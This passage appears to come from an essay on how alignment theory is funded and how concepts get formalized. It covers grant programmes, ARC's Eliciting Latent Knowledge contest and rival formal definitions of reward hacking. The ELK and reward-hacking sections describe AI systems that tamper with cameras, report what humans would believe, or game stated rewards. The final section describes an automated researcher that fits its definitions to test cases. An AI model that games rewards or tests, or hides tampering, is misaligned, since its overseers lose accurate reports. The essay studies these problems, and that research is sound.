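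Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications, which would mean that about one in thirteen succeeded. The winning projects reportedly include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Some of the money therefore went to theory, but the totals don't show how much.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists five criteria for the first stage: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. A feasible proposal needs clear objectives, a method and expected outcomes, and an actionable one needs "clear, tangible outputs". The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones.

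A theorist who plans to prove a theorem in an existing framework can meet these conditions fairly easily. Someone who wants to find out whether "manipulation" has a workable definition can promise a report, but she can't honestly say what definition she will have by the sixth month. Under Wentworth's selection model, she would be less likely to apply or to get a second grant. It helps her that the rules call for original work that goes beyond incremental improvement, and that second-stage applicants had four weeks to develop their proposals with an expert. Publicly funded grants need some such conditions, and nobody outside the programme can see how strictly its judges applied them.

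The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has shifted funding toward mathematics. Its Safeguarded AI programme had planned to fund both mathematical tools and a team to build machine-learning systems that use them. In late 2025, the programme cancelled its selection of the machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme director said he would probably have selected nobody. He now expected many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

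ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to the mathematical tools and left the existing contracts for mathematical work unchanged. It has become less hopeful about timely international agreement on the programme's original safety procedure, and now focuses more on making society resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the new aim as a broader "mathematical assurance toolkit" that will first have to prove its value in cybersecurity.

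In 2025, Open Philanthropy (which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Most of the areas called for experiments on language models, although a few, such as the study of what neural networks tend to learn, left room for theory. Because the $40 million covered all 21 areas, it doesn't show how much theorists received.

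### Do formal successes bring money to theory?

The best evidence that formal results can affect funding is that Open Philanthropy named the review of logical induction as a reason for its 2017 grant to MIRI. But the reviewed papers made Open Philanthropy less generous in 2016, and its largest grant to MIRI came when MIRI was publishing less. ARIA shifted toward mathematics because faster progress in machine learning made its planned work in that field less necessary, not to reward a theorem.

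Theory can also attract funders because it is unpopular elsewhere. Open Philanthropy counted it in MIRI's favour that traditional funders were unlikely to support its work, and Dewey thought other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect agent design than other alignment work. Soares reasoned similarly when a reviewer recommended research on a known flaw in a popular learning algorithm. He agreed that the research was worthwhile, but expected existing machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

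### Do experiments draw money away?

People who hold this view usually point out that experiments produce results sooner, the advantage that drives Wentworth's selection model. The Alignment Project's milestones also suit researchers who can predict what they will have finished by next month. Dewey described a further disadvantage for theory. He expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from bringing more machine-learning experts into the field, and few of them were interested in highly reliable agent design.

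In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the opposite complaint, that too many people were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models. Very few were working on what he saw as the main difficulty, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. He respected Christiano, who by then led ARC, but was deeply sceptical of ARC's attempt to make progress through elaborate mathematical proofs. Progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often with crude tricks, and he expected alignment to work the same way. He had similar doubts about MIRI's work on decision theory.

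His complaint was about what the field should work on, and he gave no figures on how its money was divided. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, but he did not count theorists separately. He did not oppose conceptual work as such. The research he liked best started with ideas about which methods might work on superhuman systems and then tested them on current models.

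Aschenbrenner and Wentworth can both be right about the facts, since a field could have more theorists than Aschenbrenner would like and still make it hard for any of them to keep their funding. Finding out whether experiments draw money away from theory would require comparing theoretical and experimental proposals of similar quality, including rejected ones. The published totals don't allow this comparison because they neither separate the two kinds of work nor describe the rejected proposals.

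### Does money within theory go to what can be formalized?

This claim bears most directly on the selection of concepts, but it has the least support from evidence about funding. Soares's explanation of why MIRI worked with logical sentences shows that available mathematics influenced research, but not that funders preferred the result. The Alignment Project's demand for tangible outputs probably helps theorists who already have a suitable formalism, but a philosopher could also promise a careful argument as an output, and the programme welcomed people from many fields.

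In 2025, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, drew a related distinction between legible and illegible AI safety problems. He called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to release or permit an AI system while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may go ahead without a solution. He argued that solving legible problems can have little value or even do harm, because it brings release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

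Suppose a company will release a system as soon as it has solved the only problem its leaders can see, which will take five years. A second problem, which they can't see, will take eight. If extra funding solves the visible problem two years sooner, the company releases the system after three years, when the second problem is still five years from a solution instead of three. The funding brings the release forward only if the leaders would otherwise have waited for a solution. If they would have released the system after three years anyway, solving the visible problem by then makes the system safer and leaves just as much time to work on the second.

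A problem can be legible without an exact definition. A minister can understand that people trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice, although nobody has precisely defined "dangerous advice". Logical induction has an exact definition, but few ministers would delay a product because its reasoning fell short of the criterion. A definition may make a problem legible to researchers first, as Armstrong's failed proposal did for the off switch. A definition might also mislead leaders who hear that someone has "solved" a concept like corrigibility and don't know that the solution covers a narrower version.

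Wei Dai's argument gives funders a reason to care about problems that are hard to explain, but it doesn't measure how much they spend on them. To test whether funders favor concepts that are easy to define, researchers would need a list of theoretical proposals, with judgments of each concept's importance and ease of definition made before the funding decision. The claim would have support if funders more often chose the easily defined concepts among equally important ones. Open Philanthropy's reviews came close to collecting such judgments, since they scored relevance separately from technical merit, but they covered a handful of papers from one group.

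## Ways to correct for the selection

### Scoring progress against a fixed list

A research group could correct for its choice of concepts by listing the important ones before it starts work and scoring its progress against the whole list. Suppose it lists ten concepts and divides 100 points among them by importance. Three years later it has attempted five and defined four, a success rate of 80 percent on the concepts it attempted. If those four are worth only 24 points in total, its score against the whole list is 24 percent.

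MIRI's 2014 agenda listed topics in advance, but only those MIRI considered tractable. MIRI's later progress scores came closer to this remedy, until it merged its two weakest categories with a stronger one. A list therefore needs a rule about changes. The group will sometimes have to add, split or merge concepts, for instance when someone introduces an idea like gradual disempowerment, but it should keep publishing the original list's score too.

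Assigning the points is the hard part, because people who disagree about alignment will disagree about which concepts matter. Several of them should therefore assign points separately, and the group should publish every score. If one judge's points give the group a score of 24 and another's give it 60, readers can see that the judges disagree about the concepts' importance and not about the mathematics. The list will still omit any concept that nobody has thought of yet.

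### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prizes

A list can measure how neglected a concept is, but people also need an incentive to try to formalize it. The nearest example in alignment is a contest that ARC ran in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem Alice works on in Wentworth's selection model.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and another that picks actions whose predicted futures look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, and the predictor may "know" this even though the footage looks fine. The running example is a camera pointed at a diamond. Researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the predictor knows. They hope to get a direct translator, which reports what happened to the diamond, but they may get a human simulator, which reports what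 a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only when the footage is misleading, and people can't check those cases.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had already described. A proposal could win up to $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. An entrant could therefore win money for a strategy that ARC later broke, provided it failed in a new way. This contest might have paid Alice, who left the problem because she had nothing to show for her work.

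The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals in all, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totaled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal, not counting the time ARC spent judging. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC had a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

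One of those families failed because it lacked a definition. Suppose a robber hides the theft of the diamond by raising a screen that shows fake footage in front of the camera. He raises it in one second, then in half a second, and faster each time until, on the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives almost the same answer for both, while a human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". Trainers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has changed only a little.

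But the trainers then need to define "a little". The obvious definition is a small change in the predictor's internal state, but if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state that may represent an enormous change in the world. ARC had found no formalization of continuity that avoided such problems.

The contest shows that a modest sum can get many people to attempt a hard problem within weeks. It gives less reason to expect new ideas, because most entrants proposed approaches that ARC had already considered. They had all started from a report full of ARC's strategies, which may explain some of the overlap. ARC also warned that its judging was fuzzy and slightly inconsistent, so the lack of a prize is weak evidence of a proposal's value. ARC offered prizes only for the problem it was already working on. To correct for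 selection across a whole field, a funder would have to take its prize topics from a list like the one above and pay most for important concepts that few people had tried to formalize.

### Judging a definition by what it leaves out

The remedy for substitution is to test a definition against the informal concept before relying on theorems about it. Shimi, who described the urge to formalize too early, suggested ways to resist it. One is to collect clear examples and non-examples of the concept first. Another is to assume the definition is wrong and look for where it fails. He did this with his own formula for goal-directedness by searching for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. He also recommended building several toy models that contradict one another, so that nobody can adopt one without further thought. Wentworth, replying to him, doubted that anyone could get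 a good definition from fewer than three uses of a concept, and compared the process to fixing a point on a map by triangulation.

Reward hacking, or scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly at the real aim, is a good concept to try these tests on because two groups have defined it differently. In the usual example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

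Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they call the first formal definition. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the total rewards it can expect under two reward functions, one stated and one true. The two functions are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

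so that an improvement by one measure is a loss by the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the stated reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers the second. The stated reward and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the stated reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot doesn't choose at random which rooms to clean.

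This changes once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected stated reward and an expected true reward of 0.5. One that always cleans just the kitchen has a stated reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot does better on the stated reward, but the owner prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, two reward functions avoid such reversals only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

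The non-examples show a weakness in this definition. Suppose the stated reward values the kitchen at 0.99 instead of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic, 99.5 percent of the time, gets 0.995 under both the stated and true rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0.99 under the stated reward and 1 under the true one. The two rewards rank these robots differently, so the pair is hackable, yet a robot that maximizes the stated reward will clean all three rooms, as the owner wants. Assuming that the definition is wrong also helps find a failure in the other direction. A reward that never varies is unhackable, although it gives the robot no reason to clean anything.

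Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It covers any possible reversal because nobody can predict well which policies training will pass through. That is reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee before training begins, but if nearly every reward counts as hackable, the definition can't separate dangerous rewards from harmless ones.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started from non-examples. If designers train a system on the exact opposite of what they want, it will do badly, but this isn't reward hacking because the stated reward was never a reasonable stand-in. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure everything against a base policy, such as typical human driving. A stated reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In a traffic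 simulation, for example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The proxy is hackable if optimizing it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{optimized}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The table applies both definitions to the same cases, with random policies allowed.

| Case | Informal judgment | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
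|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles for power-ups | Hacking | Hackable | Hackable, if points go with progress in the base policy's races and it races better |
| Stated reward is the opposite of the true one | Not hacking | Hackable | Not a proxy |
| Stated reward slightly undervalues the kitchen | Harmless | Hackable | Not hackable |
| Stated reward never varies | Useless | Unhackable | Not a proxy |
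| Optimized system is mediocre but beats the base policy | Unclear | Hackable | Not hackable |

The second definition matches the informal judgments better, but the last row shows where it could fail. Suppose the best possible true reward is 100, the base policy gets 50 and the optimized system gets 60. Under this definition, that isn't reward hacking. The same system would be reward hacking if the base policy got 70, provided that the proxy also correlated with the true reward under that policy. When the base policy is poor, a proof that a reward isn't hackable guarantees very little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its method rules out reward hacking, and notes that it is less strict than the earlier one. Other researchers evidently find the definition useful, but a less strict definition also makes such a proof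 easier.

Applying Wentworth's demand for three uses to reward hacking gives mixed results. A definition might be used to check a reward before training, to design training that avoids hacking, or to detect hacking in a finished system. The older definition suits the first use. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suits the second, since they prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves if training penalizes a system for straying from the base policy. They tested such penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and on a language model trained from human feedback. Neither definition helps much with detection, because both require knowing the true reward, which people seldom have in a form they can calculate.

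### Definitions that survive optimization

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* sets a higher standard, which is to find a concept's "True Name", a mathematical formulation that stays right even when something optimizes hard against it. He illustrates how a formulation can fail with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. His test for a True Name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

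His example of success is Shannon's mutual information, as in his story about the military code. He argues that if a device's leaked radio signal has zero mutual information with its internal signals, no adversary, however clever, can learn anything about those signals from the leak.

A commenter pointed out that the formula was right about the radio but left out another channel that the engineers needed to protect, the device's power use. Suppose the secret is one random bit, the radio leaks a second random bit, and the device uses more power when the two bits match. Neither the radio signal nor the power use alone reveals anything about the secret, but an adversary who measures both can work it out.

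Another commenter objected that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let $u$ be the true value of an outcome, and let $v$ be a proxy that is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from it. If $x$ is the best outcome according to the proxy and $y$ is the best in truth, then

$$u(x) \ge v(x) - \varepsilon \ge v(y) - \varepsilon \ge u(y) - 2\varepsilon,$$

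so maximizing the proxy costs at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't cover the cases that matter most for reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic examples the proxy is arbitrarily far from the true reward in some situations, usually ones that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches.

Scott Garrabrant agreed with most of the post but thought that robustness to optimization follows from having the right formulation and doesn't explain what makes it right. Wentworth accepted this, adding that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. Robustness is probably too strict a standard for a first definition, but it suits a concept like corrigibility, where the system under control may be looking for gaps in the definition.

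All these tests take time, and none has a fixed threshold for passing. A theorist who chooses her own test cases may choose ones that her definition handles well, so it helps if someone else supplies some of them.

### A public register of attempts

Alignment theorists could adapt psychology's Registered Reports by keeping a public register. Before starting, a theorist would enter the concept, a few cases that any definition must get right, and a date for reporting back. On that date she would record whether she had defined the concept, narrowed it or given up, and what had gone wrong.

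A register would be useful even if many people forgot to report back. Suppose theorists register 30 attempts. Twelve later report success, 5 report failure and 13 never report anything. The success rate must be between 40 percent (12 of 30) and 83 percent (25 of 30), and it is probably near the lower end, since people seldom forget to announce a success. Without the register, outsiders would see 12 successes and 5 failures and calculate a rate of 71 percent.

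Plans are harder to write for theoretical work than for experiments because theorists often change their minds about what they are defining. The register could let them amend an entry as long as the original stayed visible, so readers could also see when someone had replaced a concept with a narrower version. People who worry about revealing dangerous ideas, as MIRI did, could give only the concept's name or seal the entry for some years. Funders could hold back a small final payment until the theorist had filed an outcome, whatever it was. Theorists without grants would have to take part out of goodwill.

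The ELK contest came close to producing such a register. ARC knew how many proposals people had submitted, and its summary describes the main families, which cover about 90 percent of the proposals, and gives the counterexample that broke each family. Someone with an idea about continuity today can find out in a few minutes why it failed in 2022. However, ARC left entrants to publish their own full proposals, and most of the proposals were training methods rather than definitions.

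### What cheaper proof changes

With AI, it takes much less work to write proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) compares two projects on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. People took a year and a half to formalize the theorem, while a later team with AI assistance formalized a more precise version in three weeks.

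Autoformalization means automatically translating ordinary mathematical language into a formal language that a proof assistant can check. The proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. According to Min and colleagues, nobody has a sound automatic way to check this, and people make mistakes too. In one widely used set of 371 formalized problems, researchers found and corrected 118 human errors (about 32 percent). In another set of 672, they found at least 58.

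Researchers can compare a new formal statement with one that experts have already approved, but they must then decide when two statements are equivalent. A very strict checker rejects statements that differ only in form. But if a checker may use everything mathematicians have proved, any two theorems imply each other, and it would accept "1 + 1 = 2" as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. One compromise is right 98 percent of the time when it labels two statements equivalent, but it identifies only 48 percent of equivalent pairs.

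Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers for *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*. Under the definition they based on that survey, a formalization is correct only relative to a chosen criterion of equivalence, and any practical check only approximates that criterion. One early project relied partly on a score for how closely the wording of the output resembled an expert's version, but a formula can score well on that measure and still mean something else.

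Making proofs easier to produce does not make the hardest part of formalizing a concept like "manipulation" any easier, because people disagree about what the informal concept means. Mathematicians at least agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, but no expert could supply an approved definition of "manipulation" to compare a formalization against.

AI assistance could still make more concepts tractable to formalize. A theorist who now takes a month to work out the consequences of one definition could have an AI system do it for twenty, then discard the definitions with absurd consequences. Testing for substitution would also take less work, because she could ask for a thousand awkward cases instead of thinking up a dozen by hand, and read only those where two rival definitions give different answers. AI systems may also build new frameworks. Min and colleagues argue that great advances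 in mathematics have usually depended on new abstractions, which let people state ideas they could not have stated before. If tractability depends mostly on whether a suitable framework exists, as the existing alignment definitions suggest, then building frameworks faster would weaken the first filter.

The opposite worry is that proofs will accumulate around whatever is already easy to state. In April 2026, Min and colleagues wrote that the best method could translate 71.4 percent of the theorem statements in a Euclidean geometry test, but only because people had already formalized the underlying axioms and definitions. No method at the time attempted that step. They argued that automatic translation seemed easy mainly in areas where people had spent years building a library.

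Faster proofs could increase the bias toward easy concepts. Suppose a new theorem about a concept with an established framework takes 20 days, 2 to state it and 18 to prove it. A result about a neglected concept takes 10 times as long, with 180 days to find a definition and 20 to prove the result. If proofs become ten times faster, the first project takes 3.8 days and the second takes 182, about 48 times as long. Both projects are now faster, but a researcher who needs results has even more reason to choose the first.

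This calculation assumes that AI systems help only with proofs. If they also made the 180-day search for a definition ten times shorter, the neglected concept would take 20 days, only about 5 times as long as the easy one. Whether they can do this depends on how a good definition can be recognized. The same question affects plans to automate alignment research as a whole, because whoever trains or directs an automated researcher has to specify what counts as success. A proof assistant can check a proof immediately and reliably, but judging whether a definition fits an informal concept still takes people who understand the concept.

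An automated researcher rewarded for definitions that handle a published list of cases might find formulas that fit those cases and fail on others. Keeping some cases secret until the definition is finished would make this harder. People would have to replace the secret cases after each use, because a system that gets repeated feedback on them can gradually fit its formulas to them.
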